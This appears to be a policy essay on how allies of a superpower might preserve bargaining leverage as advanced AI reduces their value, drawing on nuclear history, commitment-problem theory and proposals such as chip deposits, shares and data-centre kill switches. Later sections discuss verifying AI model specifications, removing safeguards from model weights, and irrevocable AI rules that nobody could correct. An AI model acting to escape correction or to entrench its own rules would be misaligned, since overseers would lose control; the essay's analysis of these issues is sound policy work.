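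On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They promised a common way of testing frontier models and a public collection of results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed, which suggests the declaration posed little threat to them. Shared testing helps governments judge a model, but it doesn't give them a replacement if Washington cuts off their access.

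Leicht thinks a cheaper project would not be worth having. If Washington restricts access to the best models, a company that follows a few months behind can no longer see what to copy, and if Washington doesn't, importing is cheaper. guywj replies that this argument risks becoming a case for doing nothing. The reply is partly right, because even a weaker fallback lowers the price of the patron's model, but Chinese open models already provide such a fallback almost free. An allied model that trails the frontier is therefore mainly insurance against Beijing closing its models, and the October proposal made that insurance more valuable.

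### Nuclear weapons

Allies have bargained with nuclear latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons, as well as with the weapons themselves. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that an ally using latency needs the patron to believe both its threat to build the bomb if its demands are refused and its promise not to build it if they are met. The ally's position is strongest roughly when it is gaining the ability to make plutonium or enriched uranium, because it then has enough technology to make the threat believable but not so much that the patron doubts the promise.

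West Germany had more to bargain with than most allies. It discussed joint nuclear weapons with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958, until de Gaulle ended the talks. It later won a permanent seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, but it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. The usual explanation is that American protection made a German bomb unnecessary. In "Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint" (2015), Gene Gerzhoy argues that Bonn gave way because Washington threatened to withdraw that protection. He argues that such a threat works when the ally depends heavily on the patron's forces and believes it will keep their protection if it complies.

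South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division in 1971. It tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium but cancelled the purchase in early 1976, after Washington called the wider relationship into question. Seoul gained more by hinting openly in January 2023, when President Yoon Suk Yeol said that his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. That April, Washington agreed to regular consultations on nuclear planning and to a visit by a ballistic missile submarine, and Seoul restated its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

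Taiwan got much less for giving up its nuclear weapons programme. Washington made it stop work on plutonium in the 1970s, but some of the work continued in secret. In January 1988 a senior nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, defected to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. Taiwan could hardly demand something in return for ending a programme it denied having, and it could not risk losing its only protector.

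If Gerzhoy is right, a patron that no longer needed its allies would lose some of this control, because an ally that expects to lose protection anyway has less reason to obey. But the patron could still impose sanctions or sabotage the programme, and a hostile neighbour might attack before the first weapon was ready.

A finished arsenal is less certain to deter a state with far superior AI. Suppose such a state would gain 50 by attacking and lose 1,000 if the ally retaliated. If the chance of retaliation is above 5 per cent, the expected loss exceeds the gain, so the attacker must be more than 95 per cent sure of destroying or intercepting everything. Better sensors, hacking and missile defences might eventually make that possible, but a single submarine in deep water makes it difficult. Davidson recommends that middle powers keep the ability to retaliate as a source of leverage rather than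 for use.

Few allies could follow this advice soon. Among American allies in NATO, only Britain and France have such forces, and Britain draws its missiles from a shared stock that the US Navy maintains in Georgia. Even a secure arsenal is little use against anything short of an attack. No government would start a nuclear war because an ally had cut off its access to an AI model or outgrown its economy. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a December 2025 report on how states would behave in a race to superintelligence, reaches a similar conclusion about using nuclear threats to stop the race itself. It calls the red lines such threats would need "hazy and terminal". They are hazy because research advances gradually, and terminal because a country that has only a nuclear response can't begin with a smaller one.

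### Threatening to collapse

A very weak ally may have leverage because its collapse would hurt its patron. Troutman (2023), in *The Power of Weakness*, argues that allied governments with a shaky hold on power can win more autonomy by threatening to collapse. Such a threat is hard to fake, and a patron that ignores it may waste everything it has spent on the ally's defence. Troutman tests the argument on American relations with South Korea and Japan.

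The prospect of a neutral Japan helped Tokyo revise its security treaty with the United States in 1960. The 1951 treaty let American forces put down internal disturbances if Tokyo asked, and gave Japan no say in how they used their bases. American diplomats feared that if Washington refused to change it, Japan's conservative government would lose ground to socialists who wanted neutrality. The new treaty dropped the clause on disturbances, and Washington promised to consult Tokyo before some uses of the bases.

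But patrons have let allies fall. In April 1975 President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $722 million in military aid to save South Vietnam. The United States had already spent far more than that on the country's defence, but Congress refused, and Saigon fell before the end of the month. In 2021 the United States withdrew from Afghanistan, and the government in Kabul collapsed that August. Earlier spending may make a patron reluctant to leave, but it doesn't oblige it to stay once its leaders think the cause is lost or no longer matters.

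If an ally threatens to collapse, its patron may save the country but replace its leader. In November 1963, South Vietnamese generals overthrew and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem after American officials had let them know that Washington would not try to stop them. A government that advertises its weakness may also frighten investors and encourage its enemies. Advanced AI would further reduce the leverage an ally gets from threatening to collapse if it made the patron care less about who governs the ally. The exceptions would be countries whose collapse could spread danger abroad, for example by leaving nuclear material or powerful AI systems unguarded.

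### The Vassal's Wager

Most allies will probably stay with their patron, since every alternative has serious drawbacks. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* coined the term "Vassal's Wager" for allying with one superpower in the hope that it wins the race to superintelligence. For the wager to succeed, the patron has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a war with its rivals. It then has to respect the ally's sovereignty when the ally can't force it to.

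The risks compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the patron has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and an 80 per cent chance of passing each of three later tests if it has passed the ones before. The ally's chance of a good outcome is then only about 31 per cent.

Neutral countries would still face most of these risks. A war between superpowers or an AI system that nobody controls would endanger them too, and they would also depend on the winner's restraint. An ally that sides with a patron mainly gives up the freedom to change its mind. The warning also rests on the assumption that whoever has the best AI will eventually overpower everyone else. If progress levels off first, allies keep some means of resisting, but according to the report, they would still probably lose diplomatic leverage if American or Chinese companies automate much of their economies.

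A follow-up paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes that middle powers unite to stop the race instead of betting on a winner. Members of its proposed treaty would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members and jointly punish dangerous research, with penalties rising to complete economic isolation. The treaty would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of both world output and world population. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have more than enough output but less than 10 per cent of the population, so they would need a country like India. They would also need to act quickly, because a superpower that thought superintelligence was close might accept even complete isolation to get it.

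## Turning present leverage into guarantees that last

A patron that still needs an ally can promise it almost anything, but it may not keep the promise once it no longer needs the ally. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a promise isn't credible because the side making it will later gain by breaking it.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) showed that a shift in power can cause a war that neither side wants, even if each understands the other's motives perfectly. War is costly, so there is always some peaceful settlement that both would prefer. But a rising state cannot commit itself to demanding no more later. Its declining neighbour may therefore attack now, more because it fears the peace it will have to accept than because it fears a future invasion. For example, the growth of Russia's army alarmed German leaders in 1914. Russia could have promised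 not to push too hard against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth making because Russia would have been tempted to break it once it was stronger.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that the size and speed of the shift in power decide whether a bargain can hold. Suppose fighting destroys a share *d* of what is at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ. If both sides are patient, the declining side prefers to fight now when

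Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a deal becomes impossible once the rising state's chance of winning is set to grow by more than 25 percentage points. A rise from 40 to 60 per cent still leaves room for a deal, but a rise from 40 to 70 per cent does not. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's argument to the years before one state builds superintelligence and argues that the risk of war is significant.

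Applying this theory to alliances is an inference, because small allies do not attack their patrons. An ally's equivalent of attacking early is to use its leverage before losing it, by closing a base or halting exports. That usually hurts the ally too much, so most allies will accept worse terms each year instead.

### A promise for two years

The hypothetical ally can enforce a payment of 5 for its base this year, because a substitute would cost the patron 8. Next year the substitute will cost 3, and the ally will be able to enforce only 2.5. Suppose the patron promises 5 in both years, perhaps because it isn't sure the substitute will be ready in time. If the substitute works, the patron can save 2.5 by breaking its promise, so it will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost at least 2.5.

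In a formal model of promises to adversaries, Patell and Guest also find that the penalty for breaking a promise has to be at least as large as the gain. They show why expensive gestures don't help. If the patron spends 3 this year to display goodwill, it will still save 2.5 next year by paying less.

The simplest solution is payment in advance. The patron could pay 7.5 this year and 2.5 next year. The total is still 10, and the patron would gain nothing by breaking its promise. The ally has no reason to cheat either, since 2.5 still covers its cost of 2. But this works only for short periods. If the ally wanted 5 a year for five years, it would need 25. It can enforce 2.5 in each of the last four years, or 10 in all, so it would have to collect the other 15 this year. The patron won't pay more than 8 this year, so the ally can count on 18 at most.

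The ally needs something else to secure the rest. The patron might own property on the ally's soil that the ally could seize or shut down. A broken promise might hurt companies in the patron's country so much that its leaders would suffer for it at home. Or other countries might punish the patron, although no court can force a superpower to pay.

A group's threat of punishment is more believable if the punishment starts automatically. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025 to restore the sanctions, over Russian and Chinese objections. Allies could agree on a similar rule to restrict their exports to a patron that cut off their access to AI. But Iran was much weaker than the countries punishing it,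 and a patron could reward individual allies for not taking part.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain helped to invent the atomic bomb, then lost access to the technology and took 12 years to regain it. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, when others had assumed tons. By July 1941 a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. The American project was well behind, and in October President Franklin Roosevelt suggested working together. Winston Churchill did not reply until December, and the two projects stayed separate.

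Britain never had as much to offer again. By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken it, and Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". The heads of the American project decided they no longer needed British help, and in December Roosevelt agreed to limit what they shared with Britain. Britain retaliated by keeping its scientists at home. This slowed some American work, but the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. British officials considered building a bomb alone, but went back to Washington after finding that the work would take about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and that the bomb would probably come too late for the war in Europe.

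The Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed on 19 August 1943, barred Britain and the United States from using the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. They would share information, and the president could limit Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war. On 4 July 1945, Britain consented to the bombing of Japan. In a second document, from September 1944, the two leaders agreed to continue the collaboration after the war. But Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when a British official raised the matter that June, the Americans could not find their copy.

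When Congress passed the McMahon Act in 1946, banning the sharing of atomic secrets, it did not know about the Quebec Agreement. By then the two governments had agreed to weaken Britain's right of consent over the bomb's use to a right of consultation. Britain still had one useful source of leverage, because by the end of 1947 it was storing about 1,900 tons of Congolese uranium ore near Preston for a joint trust, and the Americans wanted the ore for their bombs. In January 1948 Britain gave them access to the ore and gave up its remaining say over the bomb's use, in return for a limited exchange of technical information. The veto had given Britain little power, since the Americans held the bombs and could have ignored Britain with almost no consequences.

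Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb and tested one in October 1952. The United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device a month later, and Congress saw little to gain from sharing, so cooperation did not resume. Britain successfully tested its own hydrogen bomb design on 8 November 1957. In July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, and at their first technical meeting in August the Americans disclosed nine weapon designs and the British seven.

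Britain's hydrogen bomb was only part of the reason. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957, which badly shook the Americans and made them want a partner. Later that month, about two weeks before the British test succeeded, President Dwight Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to change the law. Washington also wanted to put missiles in Britain, within range of the Soviet Union. The test mattered more in Congress, which allowed the exchange of weapons data only with countries that had made substantial progress themselves, and only Britain qualified.

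The 1958 agreement between Britain and the United States is still in force, and in 2024 the two governments extended it indefinitely. Unlike the Quebec Agreement, it was public and had the approval of Congress. It also gave both sides something they would lose by leaving, although Britain soon came to depend on American designs and missiles.

An ally shut out of frontier AI would find it harder to follow Britain's example. British scientists had worked on the American bomb and took home much of what they had learned. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American, and few other allies have anything comparable. Britain could also afford its own programme, while Leicht estimates that an allied frontier model would cost about $500 billion. An old AI model may be of little use against a new one, whereas an old atomic bomb can still destroy a city, and 12 years is a very long time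 in AI. If the patron's lead grew large enough, there might also be no shock like Sputnik to make it see that it needed help.

### Contracts, deposits and shares

If an ally hosts data centres in return for guaranteed access to the patron's technology, some of the patron's property is within the ally's reach. Leicht points out that a company breaking such a contract would be left with an expensive data centre and no electricity to run it.

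The ally can easily check whether it gets a new model on the promised day, but it needs its own testers to tell whether the model is as capable as the version Americans get. Washington could still override the contract, as it did with Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026, because the company would bear most of the loss. The ally's hold over the company also weakens as the chips age. If a site loses half its value every two years, only a quarter is left after four, so the contract should require the company to keep replacing the equipment. Even then, the ally would grow more dependent on the model, and the site could be attacked.

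Patell and Guest describe a deposit that would bind the US government itself. The United States would keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. Because the United States could go on using the chips, they could stay abroad indefinitely, and nobody would have to decide when to return them. But a deposit that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A very strong patron might also take its property back by force, though it would have to act before the host could destroy it.

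Shares in AI companies, by contrast, become more valuable as the patron pulls ahead. An ally that owned 2 per cent of the leading companies would receive 2 per cent of their dividends even if its bases and factories had become worthless. Ownership is easy to verify. Washington could freeze or confiscate the shares, as Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, but that would frighten other foreign investors. Shares do not provide access by themselves, so Forethought would tie investment to access guarantees. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, but the June ban still applied to Norway. A government with a large stake might also hesitate to regulate the companies or press them for lower prices.

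### Agreeing before anyone has won

A deal to share benefits is easier to reach while nobody knows who will win, because the winner will have no reason to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a possible agreement between the United States and China that whoever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent, because the first fifth of such enormous wealth is worth far more to it than the last.

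A small ally has almost no chance of winning the race, but it can affect the patron's chances. Suppose its chips raise the patron's chance from 60 to 70 per cent. The patron could then promise the ally a seventh of the winnings and be no worse off, since six-sevenths of 70 is 60. After the patron has won, the chips no longer give the ally leverage, and it has only the promise to rely on.

Uncertainty about who will win the race makes an agreement easier to sign but not easier to enforce. The two sides would also have to agree in advance on who declares a winner and how to measure the gains. A promise to share the gains could even create a new danger by giving allies a financial interest in a faster race. The best use of this period is probably to obtain shares, deposits and legal rights, which would keep some of their force after the uncertainty ended.

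### AI that refuses to attack allies

Davidson wants middle powers to insist that superintelligence refuse to help any country crush another. The patron could still outgrow its allies economically, but its AI would not attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. He thinks the United States would give up little, because it has no important need to conquer its allies and would gain their cooperation.

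The starting point would be the model specification, a document setting out how a developer's AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into it and requiring a public process for any change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a detailed specification would help countries make treaties because they would know how the AI would behave in nearly any situation, provided they could verify that it followed the specification.

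That verification is very difficult. An ally would need to know that each powerful system follows the rule and that there are no secret systems without it. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Training does not always make a model follow its specification, and anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove some safeguards. A model that follows the rule might still help build a successor without it, or invent a weapon that people could then use without the model's help.

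Davidson himself makes the most serious objection to a rule that no government could undo. The United States would have to remain unable to attack its allies even if it retrained the AI, switched it off, built a new one, changed the law or bombed the data centres. He concludes that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which Americans might consider insane. Checking such a guarantee would be more like predicting "who would win this civil war" than testing software. He instead expects control to pass to AI gradually, with no clear point after which people could no longer take it back.

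Patell and Guest see a related danger in permanent rules, which would deliberately remove developers' ability to change an AI's goals. Developers may need that ability to correct a dangerous mistake. The technique for making rules permanent could also entrench bad ones. An irrevocable guarantee might therefore protect small allies from their patron while exposing everyone to an AI that nobody could correct.

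A weaker rule that the patron could change is still worth having. If the rule were public and the law required notice of any change, removing it would at least warn the allies and give their supporters in Congress something to oppose. Stronger congressional control over the use of force would also help, if legislators wrote it carefully. Patell and Guest note that a 2014 bill covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. A short attack by machines might meet neither condition.

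### Limits built into hardware

A patron could limit what its chips or weapons can do instead of relying on an AI's behaviour. One proposal would build mechanisms into AI chips that prevent them from running systems with certain dangerous abilities. The technology may take several more years to develop. Taiwan and South Korea have a better chance than most countries of verifying such a mechanism, because they make the chips and could inspect it in the factory. But hackers could target any hidden control in a chip, and the patron could eventually make other chips without it.

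Simple limits are more promising for weapons. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that could fire only after an attack, but a machine would have to determine whether an attack had happened, and either side might deceive it. A limit based on location is easier because the weapon only has to detect its position. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering an ally's airspace. Allies would need to inspect enough of the patron's arsenal to be sure that the rest posed no serious threat. They would also lose some protection, since the same limit could stop the patron from using these weapons against an invader on their territory.

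### The power to disable data centres

Davidson also suggests that allies who supply the patron's chips should eventually demand the power to disable its data centres if the patron cuts off their access to AI. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In principle, this power would solve the commitment problem, because the penalty would grow with the value of the data centres and could easily exceed what the patron gained by breaking its promise.

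The two sides would have to be sure that the ally's power worked and that nobody could steal it or use it by mistake. Testing the power fully might mean shutting down services that hospitals and banks rely on. The patron could also build new data centres outside the scheme, so the ally would need the right to look for them.

The arrangement could make a crisis more dangerous. A patron planning to break its promise would have a reason to destroy the ally's means of retaliation first, and an ally that feared this would have a reason to act early. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. Disabling everything is also too drastic a response to a small violation, such as delivering a model a month late. An agreement to suspend chip deliveries step by step would be less frightening and more believable, though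 it would deter less once the patron had all the chips it needed.

### What to ask for first

Davidson warns that the longer allies wait to ask for binding limits, the less leverage they will have. Britain's experience supports him, since Britain had the most to offer in 1941, when it was slowest to bargain.

An ally should begin by securing things the patron cannot easily take back: trained people, technical knowledge, air defences, factories at home, and models that run on the ally's own computers. These lose value over time, but once the ally has them, they do not depend on the next president's goodwill.

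The ally should then seek access contracts and investment rights while AI companies still need foreign sites and money. When it needs a promise from the patron's government, it should ask for a public agreement approved by Congress, even if a private understanding with the president would be quicker. The Quebec Agreement shows that a secret promise may be worth little after a change of leader.

An ally that has to give up a source of leverage should do so in stages. Suppose it agrees to move production to the patron's territory for a payment of 12. If it moves everything first, it could lose the whole payment. If it moves a tenth at a time and collects 1.2 after each step, a broken promise costs it only one instalment. The weakness in this method, as Powell's analysis shows, is that a single step may shift the balance sharply. Handing over the newest chip factory could be such a step, which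 is another reason to keep it at home.

Research on verification and hardware limits needs to start now, because it will take years and allies can pay for much of it themselves. They can also ask now to see the rules that govern the patron's military AI. Agreements to disable data centres, or to make an AI's rules permanent, are much harder to time. A patron is unlikely to take them seriously until AI is far more powerful, and by then it may no longer need its allies.
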